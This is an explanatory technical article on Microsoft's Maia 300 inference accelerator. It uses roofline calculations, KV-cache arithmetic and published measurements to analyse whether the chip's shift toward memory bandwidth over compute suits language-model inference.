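# Microsoft's Maia 300: a multichiplet AI chip that favours memory bandwidth over raw compute

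## What the Maia 300 is and what it is for

The Azure Maia 300 is a processor that Microsoft designed to run language models in its own data centres. Microsoft unveiled it on 12 October 2026 and plans to put it into production from 2027. It is an accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks far faster than a general-purpose processor can. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which Microsoft already uses for much of its AI work. Each Maia 300 is a package about the size of a hand, containing several processor dies and, beside them, the memory chips that supply their data. This memory can deliver data about 2.5 times as fast as that of the chip's predecessor, Maia 200, but the capacity for arithmetic did not increase as much.

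### Training and inference

A language model consists mainly of a large collection of numbers, called weights. To use the model, a computer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then multiplies those lists by the weights, layer after layer, until the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The computer picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and many of the multiplications can run in parallel. An accelerator therefore devotes much of its silicon to multipliers and adders, whereas a general-purpose processor needs more of its silicon to handle programs with many branches and exceptions.

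Training sets a model's weights. The model predicts the next token of existing text, and the training program measures the error, works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts every weight slightly. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. In inference, the weights stay fixed. Waters (2026), in *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 Inference Chip to Cut AI Serving Costs*, defines inference as the phase when trained models produce text, images and other outputs. A company pays for training when it makes a model but pays for inference at every request, so the inference bill grows with use. Waters reports that the cost of generating tokens is a growing share of AI spending as services move from pilots into everyday work.

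Inference has no backward pass, so a chip designed only for inference doesn't have to keep every layer's intermediate results for one. It can also usually use lower-precision numbers. Both differences free area and power for other uses.

According to *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026), Microsoft intends the chip for three kinds of inference: reasoning over long documents or conversations, chats that need quick replies, and agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Peddie says all three depend on memory. A longer conversation leaves more data for the chip to store, and an agent calls the model many times in a row.

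### Memory, arithmetic and number formats

An accelerator uses two kinds of memory. The larger is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor in the same package. The smaller is SRAM, which is on the processor die, beside the arithmetic circuits. SRAM is much faster to reach, but each bit typically takes six transistors, so a die has room for only a little. The previous chip, the Maia 200, has 272 megabytes of SRAM and roughly 800 times as much HBM, 216 gigabytes, according to Microsoft's launch post. A model with 100 billion weights at half a byte each would fill 50 gigabytes, so the Maia 200's SRAM could hold about half a per cent of it.

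Most of the weights are therefore stored in HBM, and the processor has to fetch them from there. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can do this, is 7 terabytes (7 trillion bytes) per second for Maia 200 and 18 for Maia 300. Designers try to avoid these transfers where they can. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* that the chip's compute dies keep data in SRAM when possible instead of sending it to the HBM stacks.

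Peak compute is the number of arithmetic operations the chip could perform per second if every multiplier and adder were always busy. It is usually measured in petaFLOPS, and one petaFLOPS is a million billion operations per second. No real workload reaches the peak, and a chip may fall far short of it if its multipliers have to wait for data from memory.

A figure for peak compute also means little without the number format. Computers store numbers as patterns of bits, and an 8-bit format has 256 possible patterns while a 4-bit format has only 16. In the common 4-bit floating-point format, FP4, one bit gives the sign and the other three give one of eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6). Any other value has to be rounded to one of these.

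In exchange for the coarseness, the chip gets more done. There are two reasons:

- A multiplier works much as a schoolchild does, digit by digit, so the circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. A common 8-bit format needs products of four binary digits by four, which makes 16 small products. FP4 needs two by two, which makes four. More of the smaller multipliers fit in the same area and run on the same power.
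- The wires and registers that carry numbers to the multipliers have a fixed width. They can carry twice as many 4-bit numbers as 8-bit numbers in the same time.

Microsoft rates Maia 200 at over 10 petaFLOPS in FP4 and over 5 in FP8, the 8-bit format. One would expect this factor of two if speed depends more on how fast numbers reach the multipliers than on the size of the multipliers. FP4 also halves the data needed to read each weight from HBM, since every byte carries two weights instead of one. Borkar and Dighe (2026), two Microsoft executives, stress this second benefit in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*. In a passage that Deutscher quotes, they write that narrower numbers take up less memory and need less data movement, which leaves room for larger models, longer contexts and more users at once.

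Eight magnitudes would not work on their own for a model whose weights are mostly tiny fractions, so the industry has agreed on a format, MXFP4, in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale factor, a power of two. If the scale is 1/128, a stored 3 stands for 3/128, or about 0.023. The next block can have a different scale. The scale takes eight bits per block, so each number takes 4.25 bits on average. Microsoft's *Azure Maia for the era of AI* describes the first Maia chip as the first implementation of this family of formats, which Microsoft released together with AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Maia 300 has an enhanced version of MXFP4. According to Peddie, it can also store numbers in less than three bits and convert them in hardware.

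### The announcement of October 2026

Microsoft presented Maia 300 at the global summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. The event took place in San Jose on Monday 12 October, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reveals Maia 300 AI Chip* (2026), which quotes a Yahoo Finance report. Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the plan the company's "biggest bet yet on our own silicon".

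Microsoft says that from 2027 it will expand the Maia family to several gigawatts of power capacity and make it the primary inference system for Microsoft's own products and services. Peddie compares one gigawatt to the output of a typical nuclear reactor. A full rack of 96 Maia 300 accelerators draws up to 167 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would supply about 6,000 racks, or some 575,000 accelerators, if none of the power went to the rest of the building. Microsoft has not published an order of that size. The planned capacity is also for the whole family, and Frontier's *Microsoft Maia 300 Shifts AI Competition to Integrated Inference* (2026) points out that the company did not promise to make Maia 300 by itself the permanent primary platform.

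Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft makes ‘biggest bet yet’ on its own silicon*, takes "primary" to mean that Maia chips will handle most of the AI work behind Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants, and its other products. That may be right, but "primary" could also mean the largest of several systems, which might still carry less than half of the load. Peddie notes that Microsoft has given no share, whether in requests, computing power or money. The company also doesn't seem to be leaving its suppliers. When Maia 200 came out, ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator* described the Maia family as a supplement to chips from AMD and Nvidia, not a replacement.

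Microsoft named no outside customers either. Frontier reports that, at least for now, Maia will power services that Microsoft operates, and that other companies will not be able to rent the accelerators directly. They may still use them without knowing it, because a business that builds an application on Microsoft Foundry, the company's service for access to AI models, pays for the models' answers and does not need to choose the chip that computes them. The design is harder to judge because outsiders cannot easily test a chip they cannot rent. Microsoft leads its announcement with figures for speed and efficiency, and InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners have questioned the efficiency figure.

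Peddie had named Ignite, Microsoft's November conference, as the next event to watch for details. It seems to have brought little. The highlights in InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) include a database service, tools to govern AI agents, and virtual machines on Cobalt 200, Microsoft's own general-purpose processor, but nothing on Maia. The recap could have left out a small update, but it would probably have included a firm date for Maia 300 or a way for customers to rent one.

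### From Maia 100 to Maia 300

Microsoft unveiled its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, at Ignite in November 2023. Patel and Xie (2023) wrote that day, in *Microsoft Infrastructure*, that Microsoft was the last of the four big American cloud and internet companies to show an accelerator of its own, after Amazon, Google and Meta. It already had experience with custom hardware, as its search engine, Bing, had for years relied on chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Microsoft meant Maia 100, code-named Athena, for both training and inference. The chip carried 64 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of about 1.8 terabytes per second.

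Maia 200 followed in January 2026, and Microsoft narrowed its purpose to inference. The launch post calls it "an AI inference powerhouse". One of its first jobs was to help Microsoft's Superintelligence team generate synthetic data and do reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and is then trained to produce more like the good ones. Producing the answers is inference, even though they are then used for training.

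| | Maia 100 | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unveiled | November 2023 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
| Intended work | Training and inference | Inference | Inference |
| HBM capacity | 64 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
| Time to read the whole HBM once | 36 ms | 31 ms | 16 ms |

The last row is capacity divided by bandwidth, which is the time a chip needs to read all of its memory once. From Maia 100 to Maia 200, capacity and bandwidth grew by similar factors, 3.4 and 3.9. Microsoft prioritised bandwidth over capacity in Maia 300, which has only a third more memory than Maia 200 but can read all of it in about half the time.

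Microsoft is using Maia 200 until Maia 300 arrives. It first deployed Maia 200 in a data centre near Des Moines, Iowa, and planned a site near Phoenix, Arizona, next. By October, it was deploying the chip across the United States, Europe and Australia. Maia 200 runs models from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 was among the first), models from Microsoft's in-house MAI team, and open-source models. It also serves Microsoft 365 Copilot and AI features in Teams. It is less certain how much of Copilot runs on the chip. Chiappetta (2026), in *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster*, refers to "limited" Copilot workloads, while Peddie writes only that Maia 200 runs Copilot.

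GitHub Copilot, the assistant for programmers, and Foundry are due to move onto Maia 200 by the end of 2026. In January, Microsoft named Foundry as one of the services that would benefit from the chip, but gave no date. A service can therefore take most of a year to move onto a chip after Microsoft announces it. Maia 300 is at an earlier stage, with specifications and a plan but no production service.

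The specifications show that Microsoft chose to increase Maia 300's memory bandwidth far more than its arithmetic throughput. A package has limited area and power, so whatever the designers use for connections to memory is unavailable for multipliers. Was it sensible to favour bandwidth?

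## How to tell whether memory or arithmetic limits a language model

Extra bandwidth helps only if the multipliers would otherwise be idle much of the time for lack of data. Whether they would be depends on the model, the length of the conversation and how many users the chip serves at once. A rough estimate requires only the chip's peak compute and memory bandwidth, and the number of operations and bytes that the work requires.

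### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

An accelerator handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together, since they are available from the start. It fetches each layer's weights once and multiplies every token's list of numbers by them. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer. In decode, the accelerator produces the remaining tokens one at a time, reading all the weights again for each one.

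Within a layer, tokens influence each other through attention. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the key of every token so far by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. It then converts these sums into shares that add up to one, with higher sums becoming larger shares, and mixes the tokens' values in those proportions. The layer does this many times in parallel with different weights, and each parallel computation is called an attention head.

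A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. They stay the same for the rest of the conversation, so the accelerator can keep them in memory instead of computing them again at every step. This store is the KV cache, and its size in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. The cache saves a lot of arithmetic, but each decode step has to read the whole cache. Singh (2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever" in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*.

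Prefill accounts for most of the wait before an answer begins, and decode determines how fast the rest appears. In an August 2026 paper on Maia 200, Microsoft gives typical targets of 300 to 4,000 milliseconds for the first token and 20 to 30 milliseconds for each one after it. Operators often run the two phases on different servers, as Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*.

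### The roofline rule

Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published the standard method for this kind of question in 2009, as a way to judge programs on multicore processors. It starts from a program's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves from memory. A multiplication counts as one operation and an addition as another. The rule is:

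attainable speed = min(peak compute, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

If a chip reads 7 trillion bytes per second and the program performs ten operations on each byte, the chip can't exceed 70 trillion operations per second, however many multipliers it has. On a graph of speed against intensity (operations per byte), this limit rises in a straight line until it reaches peak compute, then stays flat. The corner, called the ridge point, is at an intensity equal to peak compute divided by bandwidth. Work with lower intensity is memory-bound, and work with higher intensity is compute-bound. Each chip has its own ridge point, so the same operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another, as *KernelSight-LM* (2026) points out.

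Microsoft puts Maia 200's peak FP4 speed at 10,145 teraFLOPS (a teraFLOPS is a thousandth of a petaFLOPS). Its memory delivers 7 terabytes per second, so the chip needs to do about 1,449 operations per byte to keep its FP4 multipliers busy, or half that in FP8. Singh puts the ridge point of Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, at 295 operations per byte in BF16, a 16-bit format.

Ridge points have tended to rise because arithmetic has improved faster than memory. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic throughput of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. Those figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations but language models don't need. The gap is probably wider for inference, since chip designers have also moved to numbers with fewer and fewer bits.

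The rule gives an upper limit on speed, and it makes some generous assumptions:

- The chip reads and computes at the same time, so a step takes as long as the slower of the two. If the multipliers have to wait for a read to finish before they start, the two times add up.
- Both the memory and the multipliers reach their advertised peaks.
- Each byte crosses from HBM to the processor once per step, and SRAM holds it for as long as the processor needs it.
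- Nothing else takes time. The rule leaves out traffic between chips, the work of starting each operation, and calculations that run outside the main multipliers, such as the exponentials in attention.

An average over a whole decode step can also hide a bottleneck, because the step consists of operations that run one after another, and some may be compute-bound while others are memory-bound. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) therefore applies the rule to each component separately and adds up the times.

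### A worked example: 70 billion weights on one Maia 200

This example assumes a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token. Its 70 billion weights take up 4 bits each, or 35 gigabytes in total, ignoring the roughly 2 gigabytes that MXFP4's scale factors would add. Like Meta's Llama 3 70B, it has 80 layers, each with 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, and each head works with lists of 128 numbers. The KV cache stores 8 bits per number.

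With a single user and almost no text in the cache, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs 140 billion operations. At Maia 200's peak, these take about 14 microseconds. Reading the 35 gigabytes of weights takes 5 milliseconds, roughly 360 times as long, so the multipliers would be idle for more than 99 per cent of the step. Adding more multipliers would not speed up generation for this user. *MLSYSIM* (2026) reports the same result from a simulation of a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, with one request at a time. Increasing bandwidth by 10 per cent cut the time per token by 8.8 per cent, but increasing peak compute by 10 per cent did not change it.

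Prefill, by contrast, is usually limited by arithmetic. For a prompt of 32,768 tokens, the multiplications by the weights take 32,768 times 14 microseconds, or 0.45 seconds, and attention adds at least another 0.14 seconds. Reading the weights once for the whole prompt takes 5 milliseconds. A server may split a long prompt into pieces and read the weights once for each, but with pieces of a few thousand tokens the arithmetic still takes far longer than the reading. Memory would be the limit only for a prompt of fewer than about 360 tokens. Ma and Patterson describe prefill as "often" compute-bound.

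Decode can also reuse weights by serving many users at once. In a batch, the chip fetches a layer's weights once and applies them to the newest token of every request. Each request adds 140 billion operations but no extra weight reads, so intensity rises by 4 operations per byte with every request and reaches the ridge point at a batch of about 362.

Changing the number format doesn't necessarily move that point. With 8-bit weights, the chip would take twice as long both to read the weights and to multiply them, so the balance would stay at a batch of 362. Mixing formats does move it. Dighe and Levin (2026) explain in *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* that the chip can also multiply 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. If it does so at its FP8 speed, a batch of about 181 is enough.

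All this leaves out the KV cache. Each token occupies 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 1 = 163,840 bytes of it, so a conversation of 32,768 tokens fills about 5.4 gigabytes. All users share the same weights, but each needs a separate cache because it holds the keys and values of that user's own text. A batch of 32 therefore requires reading the weights once and 32 different caches. Requests that begin with the same instructions can share one stored copy of that part of the cache, although Singh counts this as saving memory capacity, not bandwidth.

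Attention over those 32,768 tokens adds 4 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 32,768, or about 86 billion, operations, because each of the 64 query heads does one multiplication and one addition for each number in the keys and values. With the 140 billion for the weights, a request needs 226 billion operations per token. The table shows the best performance that the roofline rule allows.

| Requests in the batch | Data read per step | Operations per byte | Shortest possible step | Tokens per second, all users | The same without a KV cache to read |
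|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 GB | 6 | 5.8 ms | 173 | 200 |
| 8 | 78 GB | 23 | 11 ms | 718 | 1,600 |
| 32 | 207 GB | 35 | 30 ms | 1,083 | 6,400 |

Going from 8 requests to 32 quadruples the number of users but raises total output by only half. As the batch grows, the 35 gigabytes of weights matter less, and intensity approaches an upper limit of 226 billion operations divided by 5.4 gigabytes, or about 42 operations per byte. The ridge point is 34 times as high. Singh derives the limit for any model of this kind as the sum of two terms, which here are 16 operations per byte from attention and 26 from the weights. As the text gets longer, the second term shrinks while the first stays the same.

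Maia 200 could not hold a much larger batch, because its 216 gigabytes of HBM have room for only 33 such conversations after storing the weights. A target of 30 milliseconds per token also limits the batch to 32, and a target of 20 milliseconds would limit it to 19. In the batch of 32, arithmetic takes about 1 of the 30 milliseconds, even if attention runs at the slower FP8 rate, so more bandwidth could shorten the step almost in proportion.

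The example depends heavily on conversation length. The caches account for more than half of the reading once the batch size times the context length exceeds about 214,000 tokens, or about 6,700 tokens for each of 32 requests. With 16-bit weights and a 16-bit cache, Singh puts this crossover at 13,400 tokens per request. It is lower here because four-bit weights are a quarter the size of 16-bit weights, while an 8-bit cache is only half the size of a 16-bit one. Short conversations make much better use of the multipliers. With 1,000 tokens of context each, the caches of 362 users fit into 59 gigabytes, and the multiplications by the weights are then right at the ridge point, although attention remains memory-bound.

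### Measurements on real chips

The calculation assumes ideal hardware, so it needs checking against measurements. The most detailed measurements come from *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025), which examines why throughput stops rising at large batch sizes. Many engineers had assumed that the GPU runs out of arithmetic capacity. The team ran four models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights on an H100, using requests of 161 input and 338 output tokens, and recorded the chip's activity during each operation.

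A model with 2.7 billion weights produced 225 tokens per second for a single request and 7,607 for a batch of 256, only 33.8 times as many. Attention, whose intensity stayed between 0.5 and 1 operation per byte at every batch size, caused the shortfall. That intensity matches the formula's prediction for these models, because they store 16-bit numbers and give each query head its own keys and values. At the largest batches, attention used 93 to 96 per cent of the bandwidth that the team took as the hardware's maximum. The processor spent more than half of its cycles during attention waiting for data.

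The same experiments show that bandwidth isn't the only limit. Memory reads averaged only 48 per cent of their maximum rate across decode for the smallest model and 77 per cent for the largest. With the smallest model at a batch of 512, the GPU sat idle for up to 30 per cent of the time while the host processor prepared the next step. Recasens and colleagues filled these gaps by running several copies of the model on the same GPU, which raised throughput by about a third.

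More recent work extends the finding to longer texts. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) measured two models with 4 and 8 billion weights on an Nvidia H20. With a complete cache and a long context, throughput stayed comparatively flat as the batch grew, because the chip had to read a separate history for each added conversation. *HiKV* (2026) used a modelling tool to estimate that the cache makes up about 20 per cent of Llama 3 8B's memory traffic for one long request and over 90 per cent for 64. The two figures are consistent. If the cache is a quarter the size of the weights, one cache makes up 20 per cent of the total, and 64 caches, at 16 times the size of the weights, make up 94 per cent.

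Memory capacity can limit throughput before bandwidth does. *DualDecoder* (2026) estimates that serving with the full cache in GPU memory loses 72 per cent of the throughput that a larger batch would allow. This probably overstates the effect of capacity alone, because the estimate scales throughput in proportion to batch size. With full caches, throughput would grow more slowly than the batch because the added requests would compete for bandwidth, as the worked example shows.

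Software may not be able to use all of a chip's memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs, with one request at a time. It compared the time each step took with the time the GPU would need to read the weights and cache at full bandwidth. In the main test, the L4, a small GPU with 0.3 terabytes per second, achieved 81 per cent of its bandwidth. The H100, with 3.35 terabytes per second, achieved only 27 per cent, so it was about four times as fast as the L4 despite having eleven times the bandwidth.

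Chen attributes much of the gap to launch overhead. A decode step runs many small programs, which the host processor normally starts one by one, and on a fast GPU starting them takes a noticeable share of the time. Nvidia's CUDA Graphs feature, which records the sequence once and replays it, made the H100 1.26 times as fast but the L4 only 1.03 times as fast. This supports Chen's explanation but leaves part of the gap unexplained, since the H100 still took 11.8 milliseconds for a step that would take under 5 at full bandwidth. Commercial serving software already uses this feature and larger batches, so the loss there should be smaller. Still, the result suggests that 2.5 times the bandwidth may not make decode 2.5 times as fast.

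Microsoft timed 6,143 matrix multiplications on Maia 200, using sizes that occur in inference and reading the inputs from HBM each time. Compute-bound multiplications reached up to 99.7 per cent of peak compute in BF16 and 96 per cent in FP8. Memory-bound multiplications reached at most 51 per cent of peak bandwidth in BF16 and 56 per cent in FP8, which Microsoft attributes to the small size of the matrices. At those rates, the weights in the worked example would take 9 or 10 milliseconds to read instead of 5. Because the chip gets much closer to its peak compute than to its peak bandwidth, the advertised ridge point understates how much work is memory-bound in practice.

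By the roofline rule, one result in the same paper is either wrong or incompletely described. Microsoft reports running Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, at 2,434 tokens per second on "a Maia 200 chip" with 16,384 tokens of context, and describes the test as decoding one token at a time. The weights and cache take up at least 15 gigabytes, far more than the SRAM can hold, so the chip must read them again for each token. At 7 terabytes per second, it can do so fewer than 500 times per second, about a fifth of the reported speed. Microsoft may have used several chips or counted several requests together, but the paper doesn't mention either.

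### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use a mixture of experts rather than a dense design. A layer in such a model contains separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 256 experts per layer. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore have far more weights than a dense one without needing more arithmetic per token.

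With a single request, the chip also reads only the chosen experts. This saving mostly disappears in a batch, because different tokens go to different experts. If a layer has 128 experts and the router sends each token to 8 of them, spreading tokens evenly, a batch of 32 tokens uses about 112 experts. The chip has to read nearly all of the layer's weights, yet each expert processes only two or three tokens on average. To give each expert the 362 tokens that would balance a Maia 200, an operator would need a batch of about 5,800 tokens.

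Published analyses agree that memory can be the limit in models split into experts. *LatentMoE* (2026) calculates that Nvidia's GB200 needs about 1,250 operations per byte before arithmetic becomes the limit, and that the experts of a model with 235 billion weights fall short of this at the small batches that quick replies require. *Sieve* (2026) examined how many tokens reach each expert in practice and classed experts that received only a handful as memory-bound. In Mixtral, an early model of this type, almost no experts were memory-bound once the batch reached 64, but in newer models the share was notably larger even at big batches. Newer designs tend to have more experts and use a smaller fraction of them, and *MoESD* (2025) shows that this sparsity raises the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit.

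Operators can gather tokens from many chips for each expert, and the links inside a rack are there partly to do this. Gathering tokens raises the arithmetic intensity of the experts but not of attention, because each user's cache is used only for that user.

Ma and Patterson list several trends that strain memory capacity and bandwidth, including mixture-of-experts models, longer contexts, reasoning models that write long chains of thought before they answer, and models that handle images and video. Of the trends they list, only diffusion, in which a model drafts all the tokens at once and then refines them, mainly needs more arithmetic. If text diffusion replaced token-by-token decoding, a chip built around bandwidth would be a poor choice.

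### Compressed attention and speculative decoding

The intensity of attention depends on how many query heads use each stored number, so it isn't always 16 operations per byte. In the original design, every query head has its own keys and values, and attention does about one operation per byte with 16-bit numbers. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) contrasts that with the 295 that an H100 needs. In *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), Noam Shazeer proposed that all query heads share a single set of keys and values. The model in the worked example falls between these two designs, with eight query heads sharing each key-value head.

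DeepSeek's models go further with multi-head latent attention (MLA). For each token, a layer stores one compressed list of 576 numbers, which all 128 query heads share. The heads use most of the list twice, first in place of the keys and then in place of the values. The cache takes 35,136 bytes per token in an 8-bit format, less than a quarter of what the 70-billion-weight example needs, although DeepSeek's model is several times larger. *NVFP4-MLA* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the intensity of attention rises to 484 operations per byte, about 15 times that of a comparable model with shared heads. Maia 200's ridge point in FP8 is about 725 operations per byte, so this kind of attention would still be memory-bound on that chip, but no longer by a wide margin.

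Speculative decoding can close the rest of the gap. A small draft model, or a few extra layers attached to the main one, predicts the next few tokens. The main model can check them in parallel, in a single pass, because the tokens are already available, as in prefill. It keeps those before the first one it rejects. With three predicted tokens, the chip processes four positions per request while reading the weights and the cache once, so intensity rises roughly fourfold.

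For the dense model with 32,768 tokens of context, that lifts the ceiling from 42 operations per byte to about 168, still far below Maia 200's ridge point. The extra arithmetic adds almost no time, because the multipliers would otherwise have been waiting. At short contexts, it starts to add time. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on H100s with vLLM, a widely used serving program. On school mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, the speed-up fell from 1.73 times with one request to 1.21 times with 128. The fall follows from the roofline rule. Every rejected guess adds time once an H100 running 16-bit weights passes its ridge point at about 295 positions, and 128 requests with four positions each make 512.

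*AgentSpec* (2026) found a sharper decline with programming agents on Qwen3-8B, from a speed-up of more than 2.5 times at a batch size of 1 to a slowdown above 32. The rule predicts that the slowdown would start at a larger batch for short guesses, so software overheads probably contribute. But *MagicDec* (2024) showed that beyond a certain context length, reading the caches takes up so much of each step that speculative decoding helps even large batches, and its benefit tends to grow with the batch size.

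Mixture-of-experts models complicate this, because the guessed tokens may need different experts. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out that in a model that uses two experts per token, three guesses can require six experts, which triples the expert data to be read. The actual penalty seems to be smaller. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) measured the ratio of a checking step's time to an ordinary step's time, where 1 would mean that checking adds no time. The measured ratio was higher than a count of bytes predicts, by 0.06 for Mixtral and by 0.37 for a model with many small experts. At moderate batch sizes, the penalty largely vanishes, because the chip is already reading nearly all the experts. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) adds that mixture-of-experts models rarely become compute-bound, which leaves spare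 arithmetic capacity for checking guesses.

The strongest evidence that arithmetic can limit decode comes from combining the two techniques. Ni and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, ran DeepSeek-R1 with three guessed tokens on the company's Rubin GPU. The guessed tokens raise the intensity of attention from 484 to 1,934 operations per byte, which is above Rubin's FP8 ridge point of 911. Attention is then compute-bound, and faster memory would not speed it up. To test this, they moved both the cache and the arithmetic of attention from 8 bits to 4. The cache shrank by a factor of 1.6, but attention ran up to 2.8 times as fast, which the smaller cache alone could not explain. Across 39 combinations of context length and batch size, attention ran 1.87 times as fast on average. Nvidia has an interest in showing uses for its FP4 arithmetic, but anyone can recalculate the intensity from the published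 dimensions of DeepSeek's model.

This contradicts Singh's conclusion that "Decode is memory bound everywhere that matters". Singh's calculations are for Llama models with shared key-value heads, and the conclusion is sound for those. For a model with MLA and speculative decoding, an intensity of 1,934 would be more than twice Maia 200's FP8 ridge point. It would exceed Maia 300's by a larger factor, because Maia 300 can do less arithmetic for each byte it reads. Even then, only attention would be compute-bound, and the model's experts may still be limited by how fast their weights can be read from memory.

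A buyer of accelerators would therefore want to know which kind of attention the models use. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, have published this information. Kimi-K3 uses MLA in only 24 of its 93 layers, and the other 69 keep a summary of the text instead of a growing cache, which further reduces the amount read from memory. Microsoft runs OpenAI's main models, among others, on Maia, but OpenAI doesn't disclose their design, so outsiders, unlike Microsoft, can only infer from the hardware what the chips have to run.

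## How much compute was given up for the bandwidth

Accounts of the launch differ on how much compute Microsoft gave up for Maia 300's bandwidth, and even on whether its peak compute is higher or lower than Maia 200's.

### Did peak compute rise or fall?

Amir (2026), in *Microsoft's Maia 300 swaps raw compute for a 2.5x memory bandwidth gain*, presents the design as an exchange, which most readers would take to mean that the new chip does less arithmetic than the old one. Peddie writes that compute "rises by up to 36%". However, he gives this figure in a sentence about whole racks, and a Maia 300 rack holds twice as many accelerators as a Maia 200 rack. The 36 per cent could describe a chip or a rack:

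- If each chip gained 36 per cent, its FP4 peak is 1.36 × 10,145 teraFLOPS, or about 13.8 petaFLOPS.
- If a rack gained 36 per cent with twice as many chips, each chip has only 0.68 times the peak of a Maia 200, or about 6.9 petaFLOPS.

The best evidence for the higher number is an article on a small Hungarian hardware site, HardverFokusz's *Bemutatkozott a Microsoft Maia 300 AI-gyorsítója* (2026), which lists 13.8 petaFLOPS in FP4 for a single 950-watt chip. It gives no source for the number, so the site may have calculated it from a percentage. But it appeared on the day of the announcement, a day before Peddie's article, so it can't have relied on his. Most likely both figures come from Microsoft's specifications, one as an absolute value and the other as a percentage.

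A fall to 6.9 petaFLOPS would also be hard to explain. TSMC makes Maia 300's compute dies on N2P, a 2-nanometre process, whereas Maia 200 uses a 3-nanometre one. The newer process fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation, and Maia 300 draws about a quarter more power than Maia 200. For peak compute to fall by a third despite these advantages, Microsoft would have had to remove a large share of the multipliers.

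LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) ranks Maia 300, on paper, above the chips of other large cloud companies and below the GPUs of AMD and Nvidia. The chip has 6.9 petaFLOPS in FP4 and presumably half that in FP8, which would make it slower than Google's TPU v7, with 4.6 petaFLOPS in FP8. The ranking is weak evidence about raw compute, because it may also take memory into account.

So Maia 300 very probably has a peak of 13.8 petaFLOPS, and Amir's "swaps" is right only in a relative sense. Its peak compute is 1.36 times that of Maia 200, while its bandwidth is 2.57 times as high. Compute would have had to reach about 26 petaFLOPS to grow as much as bandwidth. The evidence doesn't quite rule out a peak of 6.9 petaFLOPS, though, which would change the conclusions about some workloads.

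### The specifications side by side

| | Maia 200 | Maia 300, if FP4 peak is 13.8 petaFLOPS | Maia 300, if FP4 peak is 6.9 petaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Power | 750 W | 950 W | 950 W |
| Peak compute, FP4 | 10.1 petaFLOPS | 13.8 petaFLOPS | 6.9 petaFLOPS |
| Peak compute, FP8 | 5.1 petaFLOPS | 6.9 petaFLOPS (estimate) | 3.4 petaFLOPS (estimate) |
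| Operations per byte, FP4 | 1,449 | 767 | 383 |
| Operations per byte, FP8 | 725 | 383 | 192 |
| Bandwidth per watt | 9.3 GB/s | 18.9 GB/s | 18.9 GB/s |
| FP4 compute per watt | 13.5 teraFLOPS | 14.5 teraFLOPS | 7.3 teraFLOPS |

The FP8 estimates assume that Maia 300, like its predecessor, runs FP8 at half the speed of FP4. They may be too high, because "up to 36%" suggests that the gain differs between number formats, and FP8 may have improved by less.

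A chip's speed can improve in one number format without improving in another, because different circuits can handle them. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* attributes Maia 200's FP8 peak to the tensor units, which are blocks of multipliers built for matrices, and its much lower BF16 peak, 1.27 petaFLOPS, to the vector units, which handle a wider range of operations. That would explain why Maia 200 is four times slower in BF16 than in FP8, when doubling the bits usually halves the speed.

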